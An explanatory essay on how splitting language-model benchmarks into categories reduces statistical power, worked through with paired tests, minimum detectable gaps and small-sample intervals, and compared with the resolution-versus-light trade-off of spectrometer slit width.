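# Category breakdowns and statistical power in AI capability evaluations, compared with slit width in spectrometers

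## The question and the statistics it needs

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that every model attempts under the same rules. A model's accuracy is the share of items it gets right. Most builders of large benchmarks also sort the items into labelled categories, such as school subjects, languages or skills, and publish an accuracy for each category next to the overall one. Categories are also called slices, domains, subtasks or subgroups.

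A category breakdown can be hard to interpret when two models have nearly the same overall score. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of 12,032 multiple-choice items in 14 subjects. Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro scored 69.0% overall and Anthropic's Claude-3-Opus 68.5%. Gemini led by 3.2 percentage points in mathematics, and Claude led by 2.7 in law. Both models are long out of date, but the pattern is common. Someone who wants to know which model is better finds that each leads in some subjects, and it isn't obvious whether the breakdown makes the models easier or harder to tell apart.

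Near-ties matter more as the leading models' scores get closer. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), as little as 3 points separated the top 15 models on benchmarks in tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and law.

Users of spectrometers, which measure how much light a source gives off at each wavelength, face a similar choice. A narrower slit separates closer spectral lines but lets through less light, so random error makes up more of each reading. Finer categories likewise show more detail, but each score is based on fewer items. The comparison doesn't hold in every respect.

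### Three questions about one table

Write $\delta_k$ for model A's true lead over model B in category $k$, and $w_k$ for the share of the benchmark's items in that category. People use a category table to answer three questions, often without noticing that they have moved from one to another:

1. Is A better overall? This concerns the average lead, $\delta = \sum_k w_k \delta_k$.
2. Is A better in this category? This concerns a single $\delta_k$.
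3. Does A's lead differ between categories? This concerns a difference of two leads, $\delta_j - \delta_k$.

For Gemini and Claude, the observed values are 0.5 points overall, 3.2 in mathematics, −2.7 in law, and 5.9 for the difference between those two subjects. Gemini answered without worked examples in its prompt while Claude had five, so their scores aren't perfectly comparable. Two models with opposite strengths can tie overall, which makes the third question more interesting than the first. If model A instead leads by 2 points in every subject, the breakdown adds only noise to what we know from the overall score.

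Which question matters depends on the decision. A company choosing one general assistant for all its staff needs an answer to the first question, if its work resembles the benchmark's mix of items. A law firm needs an answer to the second. A developer trying to learn how a training change affected a model will usually care about the third.

### Why evaluators report by category

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) note in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* that a single headline score can hide uneven performance, which is why evaluators report results separately by task type, product line or user segment. This practice is usually called disaggregated evaluation.

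MMLU, the benchmark from which MMLU-Pro grew, had this purpose from the start. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected 14,079 test items in 57 subjects, with at least 100 in each, partly so that evaluators could find a model's blind spots. They found large ones in OpenAI's GPT-3, which averaged 43.9% on a test where guessing earns 25%, but whose subject scores ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry. The average alone could not have shown that the model did little better than guessing in chemistry.

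Model rankings also change between categories. On the website LMArena, people compare two models' responses and pick the better one. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted 135,634 of these votes by the topic of the prompt. MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it won 138 comparisons and lost 30. The difference between its win rates in mathematics and elsewhere was more than eight times the typical chance error, which is far too large to explain by someone having picked the most extreme result from a large table.

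Other category findings rest on much less evidence. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on GDPx, a benchmark of professional work, but judged it bad at software engineering. GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 domains, or fewer than 19 per domain on average. The judgement may well be right, but so few tasks can reliably reveal only a very large weakness.

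A second reason to report category scores is that an overall score depends on how the categories are weighted. Every overall score is a weighted average, with weights that someone chose or that came from whatever data was available. Jung and colleagues found that about 30% of the LMArena prompts concern programming, so the overall ranking leans toward what programmers want. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) combines several benchmarks of how AI affects its users, and giving each benchmark equal weight changed parts of the model ranking. Readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own if they have the category scores.

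Models become harder to tell apart as categories get smaller. When Jung and colleagues grouped prompts into topics by computer, they tried between 100 and 600 groups. More groups gave more specific topics, but each held fewer votes, and the probability that two models' score ranges overlapped grew nearly linearly with the number of groups. They chose 400 as a compromise. Combining several attributes shrinks groups faster. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) started from 5,000 diabetes patients. Of these, 620 were women over 80, and only 6 were Hispanic women over 80.

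### The chance error in one score

Saying how much a small category costs requires some statistics. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats an evaluation as an experiment: the items are a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible items, and the model's score on them estimates the score it would get on the whole population. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in that estimate. For $n$ independent items it is

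$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the item scores. For items marked right or wrong, $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, with $p$ the accuracy. A model that scores 80% has $\sigma = 0.4$, so on 1,000 items its standard error is $0.4/\sqrt{1000}$, or 1.26 points. Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many items.

Chance affects the score in two ways. Data noise comes from which items happen to be in the benchmark, and prediction noise comes from a model answering the same item differently on different runs. When the model answers each item once, the formula covers both together.

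Benchmark builders collect items from exams and websites rather than drawing them at random, and Miller himself describes the larger population as hypothetical. Kotawala (2026) points out in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* that without the assumption of random sampling, the gap on exactly these items is a fixed quantity and there is nothing to test. But almost everyone reads a mathematics score as evidence about mathematics, not just about these 12,032 items, and for that reading the choice of items is a source of error however they were collected. The standard error is best read as the error that would remain if the collection had been as good as random, so it understates the error for a benchmark with a skewed selection of items.

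*evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such calculations, observes that the evaluation literature has largely left out error bars and treated noisy estimates as deterministic measurements.

### The chance error in a gap

Suppose model A gets 81% on a benchmark of 1,000 items and model B gets 79%. If the two models had answered separate sets of items, their errors would be independent and their variances (squared standard errors) would add. The variance per item would be $0.81 \times 0.19 + 0.79 \times 0.21$, about 0.32, and the standard error of the gap would be $\sqrt{0.32/1000}$, or 1.79 points, only slightly less than the 2-point gap.

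But the models usually answer the same items, and a hard item tends to be hard for both. A paired comparison uses this by taking the difference between the two models item by item, so that shared difficulty cancels. As Kotawala sets it out, the variance of the difference on one item is

$$\sigma_D^2 = p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B) - 2\rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' results on the same item. The standard error of the gap is $\sigma_D/\sqrt{n}$. With $\rho = 0$ the last term vanishes and the unpaired answer returns. With $\rho = 0.5$ the variance falls from 0.32 to 0.16 and the standard error from 1.79 to 1.26 points.

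In item counts, a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to both models being right on about 720 items and both wrong on 120, with A alone right on 90 and B alone right on 70. The 840 items on which they agree don't show which model is better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) makes the same point about McNemar's test, the standard paired test for right-or-wrong items, by noting that its effective sample is the number of disagreements. Here that is 160, and the only evidence for A is that it was right on 90 of them and B on 70. The share of items in disagreement, 16%, is also very nearly $\sigma_D^2$, so it gives a quick estimate of the variance for two close models without computing a correlation.

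A correlation of 0.5 is near the bottom of the range Kotawala measured, which was 0.45 to 0.99 among models next to each other in the top ten of an MMLU-Pro leaderboard. The two accuracies also limit how high $\rho$ can go. At 81% and 79%, the maximum is about 0.94, which A and B would reach if A got everything right that B did, plus 20 more items.

### Significance, power and the minimum detectable gap

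A gap is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Two equally good models would produce a gap that large 5% of the time. The 2-point gap between A and B is 1.12 standard errors in an unpaired comparison and 1.58 in a paired one, so it isn't significant either way.

That result alone is hard to interpret, since a test can fail to find a gap because there is none or because the benchmark is too small. Power is the probability that the test detects a gap of a given size when the gap is real. For a true gap $\delta$ it is approximately

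$$\text{power} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{|\delta|\sqrt{n}}{\sigma_D} - 1.96\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. If A really is 2 points better, the paired test on 1,000 items has a 35% chance of finding it out. The unpaired test has 20%.

Turning the formula round gives the minimum detectable gap, the smallest true gap that the test detects with a chosen power, for which 80% is the convention. The observed gap has to clear 1.96 standard errors. Since it scatters around the true gap, the true gap must lie another 0.84 standard errors higher for four results in five to clear the bar:

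$$\delta_{\min} = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\frac{\sigma_D}{\sqrt{n}} = 2.80\,\frac{\sigma_D}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

| 1,000 items, both models near 80% | Unpaired | Paired, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 1.79 points | 1.26 points |
| Power to detect a true gap of 2 points | 20% | 35% |
| Minimum detectable gap | 5.0 points | 3.5 points |
| Items needed to detect 2 points with 80% power | about 6,300 | about 3,100 |

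So even the paired test on 1,000 items, a good size for a benchmark, can't reliably detect a gap of 3 points, and the top 15 models on one of Stanford HAI's professional benchmarks were all within 3 points of each other. In Miller's worked example, 969 items are enough to detect a 3-point gap, but the example assumes graded scores and no prediction noise, which lowers the variance to 0.11. With right-or-wrong items and the variance of 0.16 above, detecting the same gap takes about 1,400 items.

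The chance of detecting a gap falls gradually below the minimum detectable gap. A true gap of 1.96 standard errors still has an even chance of detection, so in the paired example the test finds gaps between 2.5 and 3.5 points more often than it misses them. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* describes effects below the minimum as "more often missed than found", which is too pessimistic for those just under it.

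Evaluators sometimes withhold a ranking because of the same arithmetic. *PolyRoute* (2026) tests whether systems can sort customer messages in twelve languages into the right department, with 322 items in all. At a stricter 1% significance level, its top five fine-tuned systems would have to differ by 3.6 points to be ranked reliably, but the largest gap among them is 2.8 points. Each language has about 26 items. If two systems disagree on a quarter of those, the gap between them has to reach 34 points, so the benchmark has no ranking by language.

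It is harder still to tell whether A's lead differs between categories, because the chance errors of two leads add up. If the 1,000 items are divided into two categories of 500, with the paired variance still 0.16 in each, each category's gap has a standard error of 1.79 points. Suppose A leads B by 4 points in the first category and by nothing in the second, which averages to the same 2 points overall. The first lead is significant, at 2.2 standard errors, but the difference between the two leads is 4 points with a standard error of 2.53, or only 1.58 standard errors. On these data the leads could easily be equal, so the evaluator can't conclude that A is better only at the first kind of task. The difference would have to be about 7 points, twice the minimum detectable gap for the overall score, for the evaluator to detect it with 80% power.

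## How slit width trades resolution against light

Resolving finer detail with a spectrometer makes the measurement less precise, by an amount that depends on the light source and on where the random error comes from. The simplest example is a monochromator, which picks out one narrow band of wavelengths at a time and measures how much light is in it.

### From the entrance slit to the detector

Light from the source falls on the entrance slit, a tall, thin opening. A curved mirror behind the slit turns the light into a parallel beam and sends it to a diffraction grating, a surface with hundreds of fine grooves per millimetre. The grating reflects each wavelength at a slightly different angle. A second mirror then focuses the light into a row of images of the entrance slit, one for each wavelength, running from blue to red. The exit slit stands in this row, and only the images that land on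 it reach the detector. Turning the grating brings a different wavelength onto the exit slit. (Instruments with array detectors have a row of pixels there instead and record many wavelengths at once.)

The images have some width, so those of neighbouring wavelengths overlap, and the exit slit always passes a range of wavelengths. This range is the bandpass:

$$\text{bandpass} = \text{slit width} \times \text{reciprocal linear dispersion}.$$

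The reciprocal linear dispersion is the number of nanometres of spectrum in each millimetre of the row. In the University of Maryland's *Effect of Slit Width on Signal-to-Noise Ratio in Absorption Spectroscopy*, the chemist Tom O'Haver gives an example in which 0.1 mm slits and a dispersion of 5 nm per millimetre produce a bandpass of 0.5 nm. The instrument's design fixes the dispersion, so a user changes the bandpass by changing the slit width.

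"Slit width" here means the width of both slits, which are equal in a standard monochromator. If they differ, the wider of the exit slit and the entrance slit's image sets the bandpass, according to Newport's *Spectrometer Instrumental Bandpass*. If the slits start out equal, narrowing only the exit slit therefore doesn't improve resolution. It only loses light by blocking part of the image, as *Development and validation of a cryogenic far-infrared diffraction grating spectrometer* (2024) points out.

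Each reading is in effect a weighted average of the true spectrum around the chosen wavelength. *Bandpass resolution*, a guide from the instrument maker HORIBA, describes the recorded spectrum as the true spectrum convolved with the instrument's line profile, the smeared shape that the instrument records for a perfectly sharp line. Two lines much closer together than the width of this profile merge into one. Butler and Laqua (1995), in *Nomenclature, Symbols, Units and their Usage in Spectrochemical Analysis-IX*, count two equally bright lines as resolved when the recorded intensity between them drops to 81% of the peaks.

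In *A high-speed anamorphic pupil-conjugate slit spectrograph for rapid, self-luminous sources*, Vayner and Gilroy (2026) recorded the spectrum of a burning strip of nitrocellulose. At their working slit width, the line profile was 0.92 nm wide. Potassium's two lines, at 766.5 and 769.9 nm, appeared as separate peaks, but sodium's two lines near 589 nm, which are only 0.6 nm apart, merged into one.

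### What a narrower slit costs

A continuous source, such as the hot filament of a lamp, gives off light over a wide range of wavelengths. With such a source, halving the width of both slits cuts the light reaching the detector to a quarter. The narrower entrance slit admits half as much light of every wavelength, and the narrower bandpass halves the range of wavelengths that gets through. In general, the light grows with the square of the slit width.

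In *Optimization of the Flame Atomic Emission Determination of Magnesium*, Kékedy-Nagy and Cordoş (1999) measured how the signal from a flame containing magnesium changes with slit width. They used the emission at 371.9 nm, which comes from molecules and covers a band of wavelengths rather than a narrow line. The signal followed a quadratic function of slit width almost exactly. By their fitted formula, widening the slit from 0.35 to 0.7 mm raises the signal by a factor of 4.2.

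Doubling the width of both slits quadruples the light from a continuous source but only doubles the light from a narrow spectral line, according to HORIBA's *Spectrometer throughput and etendue*. All of the narrow line's wavelengths already lie inside the bandpass, so widening the bandpass adds no light.

How much the lost light matters depends on the noise. The signal-to-noise ratio is the quantity of interest divided by the typical size of its random error. The University of Maryland page distinguishes three kinds of noise that affect this ratio.

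Photon noise arises because photons arrive at random times. If a detector receives 10,000 photons on average, its count will typically be off by the square root of that number, which is 100, or 1%. With 2,500 photons, it will be off by 50, or 2%. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore grows with the square root of the light, and for a continuous source that square root is proportional to slit width.

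Detector noise is the same size in bright and dim light. When it is the main source of noise, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the light, and so to the square of the slit width.

Flicker noise is variation in the light caused by, for example, an unstable lamp, vibration, or dust and bubbles in the sample. It is a fixed percentage of the light, so changing the slit width changes the signal and the noise by the same factor, and the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. Double-beam instruments, which measure a reference beam alongside the sample, can remove much of this noise.

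| Dominant noise (continuous source) | Noise grows with | Ratio grows with | Ratio after halving both slits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photon | square root of the light | slit width | one half |
| Detector | nothing (constant) | slit width squared | one quarter |
| Flicker | the light | nothing (constant) | unchanged |

Detector noise was the usual problem in early infrared instruments. Yagi (1955), in *Some Remarks on the Operation of the Self-Controlling Infra-Red Spectrophotometer*, derived that in one such instrument the signal-to-noise ratio rises with the square of slit width, while the resolving power is inversely proportional to slit width. Halving the slit width therefore doubles the resolving power but cuts the signal-to-noise ratio to a quarter. Averaging for longer can restore the ratio, but random error falls only with the square root of the measuring time, so the measurement must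 run sixteen times as long. If photon noise dominates instead, it must run four times as long.

### Why wider is not always better

These rules assume that all the light reaching the detector is useful. Under that assumption, opening the slits all the way would never make a measurement of a continuous source less precise. O'Haver's *Effect of Slit Width on Signal-to-Noise-Ratio in Emission Spectroscopy*, from the University of Maryland, models a common case in which much of the light is not useful. A chemist wants to measure the brightness of one narrow line from a flame that also gives off a continuous background.

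Write $w$ for the slit width in millimetres, and $A$ and $B$ for the brightness of the line and of the background (no longer for two language models). The line contributes a signal of $Aw$, since its light grows only in proportion to width. The background contributes $Bw^2$. With flicker factor $f$ and detector noise $d$, the ratio is

$$\frac{S}{N} = \frac{Aw}{\sqrt{Aw + Bw^2 + (fAw)^2 + (fBw^2)^2 + d^2}}.$$

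The first two terms under the root are the photon noise of the line and the background, squared. The next two are their flicker noise. O'Haver's starting values are $A = B = 10{,}000$, $f = 0.01$ and $d = 20$, which give these results:

| Slit width (mm) | Signal | Photon noise | Flicker noise | Detector noise | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 20 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 33 | 10 | 20 | 25 |
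| 0.3 | 3,000 | 62 | 31 | 20 | 41 |
| 0.8 | 8,000 | 120 | 102 | 20 | 50 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 245 | 447 | 20 | 39 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 346 | 949 | 20 | 30 |

At a slit width of 0.01 mm, detector noise is the largest source of noise, and opening the slits raises the signal-to-noise ratio quickly. Photon noise then becomes the largest source, and the ratio rises more slowly to a peak of about 50 near 0.8 mm. At 3 mm the signal is almost four times its value at the peak, but flicker noise has grown more than ninefold.

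To see which term does the damage, divide the squared noise by the squared signal:

$$\left(\frac{N}{S}\right)^2 = \frac{d^2}{A^2w^2} + \frac{1}{Aw} + \frac{B}{A^2} + f^2 + \frac{f^2B^2w^2}{A^2}.$$

Only the last term, the flicker of the background, increases with slit width. The background's photon noise grows in proportion to the signal, so it limits the ratio but doesn't lower it as the slit widens. If the chemist could remove the background's flicker, the ratio would keep rising toward 71, reaching about 65 at 3 mm.

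Kékedy-Nagy and Cordoş also found a best slit width for their flame. Their ratio rose until the slits were 0.55 mm wide, then fell so slightly that they considered widths up to 0.7 mm acceptable. For the most dilute solutions, they couldn't open the slits past 0.34 mm because their photometer could no longer offset the flame's strong light.

Background light can also cause a systematic error, which averaging does not remove. In O'Haver's example, a chemist measures lithium in blood serum by the light it emits in a flame. Serum also contains sodium, whose continuous emission extends to lithium's wavelength. The lithium reading is therefore too high unless the calibration samples contain the same amount of sodium, or the chemist measures the background next to the lithium line and subtracts it.

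Absorption measurements, which record how much light a sample absorbs, have another reason to limit the bandpass. A sample absorbs most strongly at the centre of its absorption band, so a wide bandpass mixes in light from the edges, where it absorbs less. For recording the true shape of a band, O'Haver suggests a bandpass of one tenth of the band's width, which keeps the error to about 0.5% for a bell-shaped (Gaussian) band. For measuring concentration, widening the bandpass to half the band's width raises the photon-limited signal-to-noise ratio fivefold, while the average error in concentration stays below 1% of the highest concentration in the calibration.

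O'Haver also asked what happens if the slit width stays constant and the dispersion changes instead, as it would with a different grating. The photon-limited ratio was always best when the bandpass equalled the width of the absorbing band. For a weak Gaussian band of width $W$ and a Gaussian line profile of width $b$, a short calculation gives the same answer. The measured absorption shrinks by the factor $W/\sqrt{W^2+b^2}$. The light is now proportional to $b$ rather than $b^2$, because the entrance slit hasn't moved. The ratio is therefore proportional to

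$$\sqrt{b}\,\frac{W}{\sqrt{W^2+b^2}},$$

which is largest at $b = W$. The peak is quite flat: a bandpass half or twice the best one lowers the ratio by only 11%. If the user widens the slits instead, the light grows with $b^2$ and the ratio keeps rising toward a ceiling, with 71% of it already reached at $b = W$.

There are even measurements for which a narrower slit gives a smaller random error. Fujii, Sano and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptual Design of a Doppler Spectrometer for 10$^2$ m/s Cross-Field Flows*, designed an instrument to measure slow drifts of charged particles in a fusion reactor. A drift of 100 metres per second shifts the wavelength of the particles' light by about 0.0002 nm. To measure such a small shift, they pass the light through iodine vapour, which absorbs at many known wavelengths and leaves a series of sharp dips that work as a ruler. They found that the error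 in reading this ruler is proportional to

$$I^{-1/2}\,\delta^{3/2},$$

where $I$ is the number of photons and $\delta$ the width of the line profile. In their instrument both are proportional to slit width, so the error is too. Halving the slit halves the light and still halves the error, because a wide slit smooths away the dips that carry the information. Simulated spectra with four profile widths, from 0.005 to 0.04 nm, agreed with the formula.

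### Where narrowing stops helping

Narrowing the slits improves resolution only while the slits are the main cause of blur. Mirrors and lenses don't focus perfectly, and according to MKS's *Resolution of Monochromators and Spectrographs*, most instruments reach the limit of their optics with entrance slits of 10 to 25 µm. Narrower slits let in less light without improving resolution. Diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes through a small opening, sets an even lower limit. Butler and Laqua use it to define an optimal slit width, which is the wavelength times the focal length of the first mirror, divided by the width of the beam. For green light of 500 nm and a focal length five times the beam width, the optimal width is 2.5 µm.

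Narrowing the slit improves resolution less and less as other sources of blur begin to dominate. Vayner and Gilroy's line profile never became narrower than 0.75 nm, however far they closed the slit. If the sources of blur are independent and have Gaussian profiles, the squares of their widths add, so the slit contributed about 0.53 nm at the working width of 0.92 nm. Halving the slit would reduce the total to 0.80 nm, a 13% improvement, but would also halve the light. Sodium's two lines would still form one peak, as they would even at 0.75 nm.

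### Slits and categories

Slit width corresponds to the breadth of a category, and the amount of light to the number of items. An overall score is like a reading taken with the slits wide open. Photon noise corresponds to the chance error in a score, since both depend on the square root of a count.

Averaging skills together combines Gemini's lead in mathematics and Claude's lead in law into one overall gap between the models, just as blending combines sodium's two lines into one peak. Averaging can do more harm to a benchmark than blending does to a spectrum, though, because opposite leads cancel while the two lines add up to a brighter peak.

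Narrowing a slit eventually stops improving resolution, and splitting a benchmark category has a similar limit. If all the items in a category test the same skill, splitting it produces two smaller categories with the same true gap. If the category mixes several skills, splitting it helps only if the split separates them. A smaller bandpass always covers a narrower range of wavelengths because wavelengths have a natural order, but benchmark categories depend on labels that someone chose. Splitting mathematics questions by length, for example, might halve the number of items in each category without separating any skills.

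Each halving of the slits reduces precision more than each halving of a category does. Halving the width of both slits quarters the light from a continuous source and halves the photon-limited signal-to-noise ratio. Halving a category halves its items, which raises the standard error of the gap by only 41% (a factor of $\sqrt{2}$) if the variance per item stays the same. To make up the loss, the spectrometer user has to measure for four times as long, while the evaluator needs twice as many items. Four halvings of the slits divide the photon-limited ratio by 16 and the detector-limited ratio by 256. Four halvings of a benchmark produce 16 equal categories and make the standard error 4 times as large.

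Narrowing a spectrometer's entrance slit removes light even at the wavelengths the user wants to measure, whereas splitting mathematics into algebra and geometry keeps all the algebra items.

Changing the grating is therefore more like splitting a category than changing the slit is. A grating that spreads the spectrum twice as widely halves both the bandpass and the light at the same slit width, so the photon-limited signal-to-noise ratio falls by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. O'Haver found that in this case the best bandpass is as wide as the absorbing band, and the same reasoning applies to a benchmark. If one model's lead lies entirely in one skill, the category most likely to reveal it is about as broad as that skill. A narrower category leaves out items that would help reveal the lead, and a broader one dilutes it with items on which the two models are equally good.

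## How much power each category loses

Suppose that a benchmark has $N$ items in $K$ categories of equal size, and that two models disagree about equally often in every category. Each category then has $N/K$ items, so the standard error of its gap is

$$\frac{\sigma_D}{\sqrt{N/K}} = \sqrt{K}\times\frac{\sigma_D}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

This is $\sqrt{K}$ times the standard error of the overall gap. The minimum detectable gap is always 2.80 standard errors, so it grows by the same factor.

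On MMLU-Pro, with $\sigma_D = 0.4$ (two close models disagreeing on 16% of items), the minimum detectable gap is 1.0 point for the overall score and 3.8 points for one of the 14 subjects, assuming the average size of 859 items. The subjects vary a good deal in size, according to the item counts in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026).

| | Items | Standard error of the gap | Minimum detectable gap | Power to detect a true gap of 2 points |
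|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole benchmark | 12,032 | 0.36 | 1.0 | over 99% |
| Mathematics (largest) | 1,351 | 1.09 | 3.0 | 45% |
| Law | 1,101 | 1.21 | 3.4 | 38% |
| Average subject | 859 | 1.36 | 3.8 | 31% |
| Philosophy | 499 | 1.79 | 5.0 | 20% |
| History (smallest) | 381 | 2.05 | 5.7 | 16% |
| A category of 100 items | 100 | 4.00 | 11.2 | 8% |

If model A is truly 2 points better than model B in every subject, the overall score is practically certain to reveal the lead, but the lead has less than an even chance of reaching significance in any given subject. B will even appear to lead in about one subject out of 14. If A is only half a point better in every subject, B will appear to lead in about five. So when two models are nearly tied and each leads in some subjects, that pattern alone isn't evidence that they have different strengths.

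Low power also distorts the gaps that do reach significance. In a category of 100 items, an observed gap must be at least 7.8 points to be significant. If the true gap is 2 points, every significant gap is therefore at least 3.9 times the size of the true one, and about one in eleven favours the wrong model.

These figures all depend on how often the models disagree. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that most benchmarks have a characteristic noise level that holds across all pairs of models, which would justify using one $\sigma_D$ per benchmark. But the disagreement counts that Kotawala lists for neighbouring models on an MMLU-Pro leaderboard give values of $\sigma_D$ from 0.07 to 0.51, with a median of 0.35. The low values come from closely related models. Two versions of one model, calme 3.1 and calme 3.2, have a $\sigma_D$ of 0.17, so a gap of 1.7 points between them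 would be detectable in an average subject. For models with less in common, $\sigma_D$ is near 0.5 and the detectable gap rises to 4.8 points.

### Comparing two categories

The difference between A's leads in two categories of equal size includes the chance errors of both, so its standard error is larger by a further factor of $\sqrt{2}$. For the test to have 80% power to detect the difference, the leads must differ by 5.4 points between two average MMLU-Pro subjects, or by 16 points between two categories of 100 items.

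Comparing one subject with all the others together loses much less power than comparing it with one other subject, because the other 13 subjects have over 11,000 items between them and add little noise. The minimum detectable difference is 4.0 points, only slightly more than the 3.8 for the gap on the subject alone. The rest of the benchmark is therefore a better comparison than any single subject for testing whether A is unusually good at law.

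*Music I Care About* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of how well models perceive music, estimated the loss by experiment. For each of six benchmark sizes, it drew ten random subsets of questions, scored several models on each, and shifted the scores to create gaps of known size. With 1,500 questions, its tests could detect a 2-point gap between every pair of models. The detectable gap rose to 6 points with 300 questions, 12 with 75, and 30 with 15. Cutting the number of questions a hundredfold thus raised the detectable gap fifteenfold, somewhat more than the tenfold increase the square-root rule predicts. Each test pooled ten subsets, so these aren't the gaps a single benchmark of each size would detect, but they grow roughly as expected.

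Some evaluators respond by running no statistical tests on their categories. *Capable but Careless* (2026) measured how often AI agents disclose information they shouldn't. Its main study had 117 items and could detect differences as small as 11.7 points. Its three subgroups had 75, 24 and 18 items. By the square-root rule, the smallest subgroup could detect only differences of about 30 points or more, and the paper presents its subgroup results only as descriptions.

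### Benchmarks that fall short before any split

Many comparisons lack power even with every item included. Kotawala turns the power formula round to get the number of items required to detect a gap $\delta$ with 80% power:

$$N^* = \left(\frac{2.80\,\sigma_D}{|\delta|}\right)^2.$$

The resolution ratio is $N/N^*$, where $N$ is the number of items in the benchmark and $N^*$ is the number it would need if the true gap between two models equalled the observed one. A pair of models counts as resolved if the ratio is at least 1.

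Kotawala first applied this to five small open-weight models on four benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, for a total of 40 comparisons. Eleven remained unresolved, even though pairing had roughly halved the number of items needed.

| Observed gap | Comparisons | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 point | 3 | 3 |
| 1 to 2 points | 4 | 4 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
| 5 to 15 points | 17 | 0 |
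| Over 15 points | 6 | 0 |

The second test used the top ten models on an MMLU-Pro leaderboard. With all 12,032 items, four of the nine pairs of models with adjacent ranks were unresolved. The number rose to six when Kotawala accounted for gaps between models that vary by subject.

A gap must be larger to count as resolved than to count as significant. A ratio of 1 means that the observed gap is 2.80 standard errors from zero, while significance requires only 1.96, or a ratio of 0.49. The models ranked eighth and ninth on MMLU-Pro differ by 0.86 points, which is significant ($p = 0.007$) but unresolved, since resolving it would take 13,086 items. For a single pair, as Kotawala acknowledges, the ratio contains the same information as the usual test. It is more useful for planning, because a benchmark's builders can use it to work out how many more items they need. But it can mislead when the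 observed gap is close to zero. Two models on Winogrande differed by a single answer, and the formula gives a requirement of 2.4 million items.

Kotawala's figures also show how much power MMLU-Pro would lose if it were split by subject, assuming that each pair's gap and disagreement rate are the same in every subject. The whole benchmark resolves five of the nine pairs. Three of those five need between 1,697 and 5,787 items, more than any subject has, and the other two need 433 and 778. A subject of average size would therefore resolve two of the nine, and history would resolve none.

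### Categories with a few dozen items

The formulas so far rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. This approximation is unreliable in a small category. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that large benchmarks can still have this problem if their results are split into sub-tasks, because the approximation then depends on the size of each sub-task. FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, had around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

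A 95% confidence interval is calculated to contain the true accuracy in 95% of repeated experiments. The normal approximation calculates it as the observed accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If a model gets 20 items out of 20 right, the estimated standard error is zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. If it gets 19 right, the interval runs from 85% to 105%.

Bowyer and colleagues tested such intervals by simulating benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items for models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 items, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, a modest shortfall that grew on smaller benchmarks. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed items, also did poorly.

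Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements for a single score. The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy that the observed score doesn't contradict at the 5% level. With $\hat p$ the observed accuracy, $n$ the number of items and $z = 1.96$, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}.$$

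The centre of the Wilson interval is roughly the accuracy the model would have with two more right answers and two more wrong ones, which pulls extreme scores toward 50%. For 20 right out of 20, the interval is 84% to 100%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with 30 observations and a score of 88%, where the normal approximation gives 76.3% to 99.6% and the Wilson interval is 71.9% to 95.5%. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) reports that the Wilson interval stays close to its nominal coverage with as few as three trials.

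The other replacement is a Bayesian interval, which treats all accuracies as equally likely beforehand and updates on the results. After $S$ right answers out of $n$, the accuracy follows a Beta distribution with parameters $1+S$ and $1+n-S$, and the interval is its middle 95%. For 20 out of 20, it is also 84% to just under 100%. The simulations favored this method somewhat, because they drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. But Bowyer and colleagues found that it generally still did at least as well as the normal approximation when the accuracies came from other distributions. They also recommend a Bayesian method for the gap between two models on the same items, where all the non-Bayesian intervals they tried performed badly on small samples.

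A small category may have too few disagreements between two models for any gap to be statistically significant. If the models are equally good, each item on which they disagree is a coin toss. The exact two-sided probability that every disagreement favours the same model is 6.3% with five disagreements and 3.1% with six, so a result can be significant at the 5% level only if the models disagree on at least six items. In a category of 26 items with 16% disagreement, they will typically disagree on about four.

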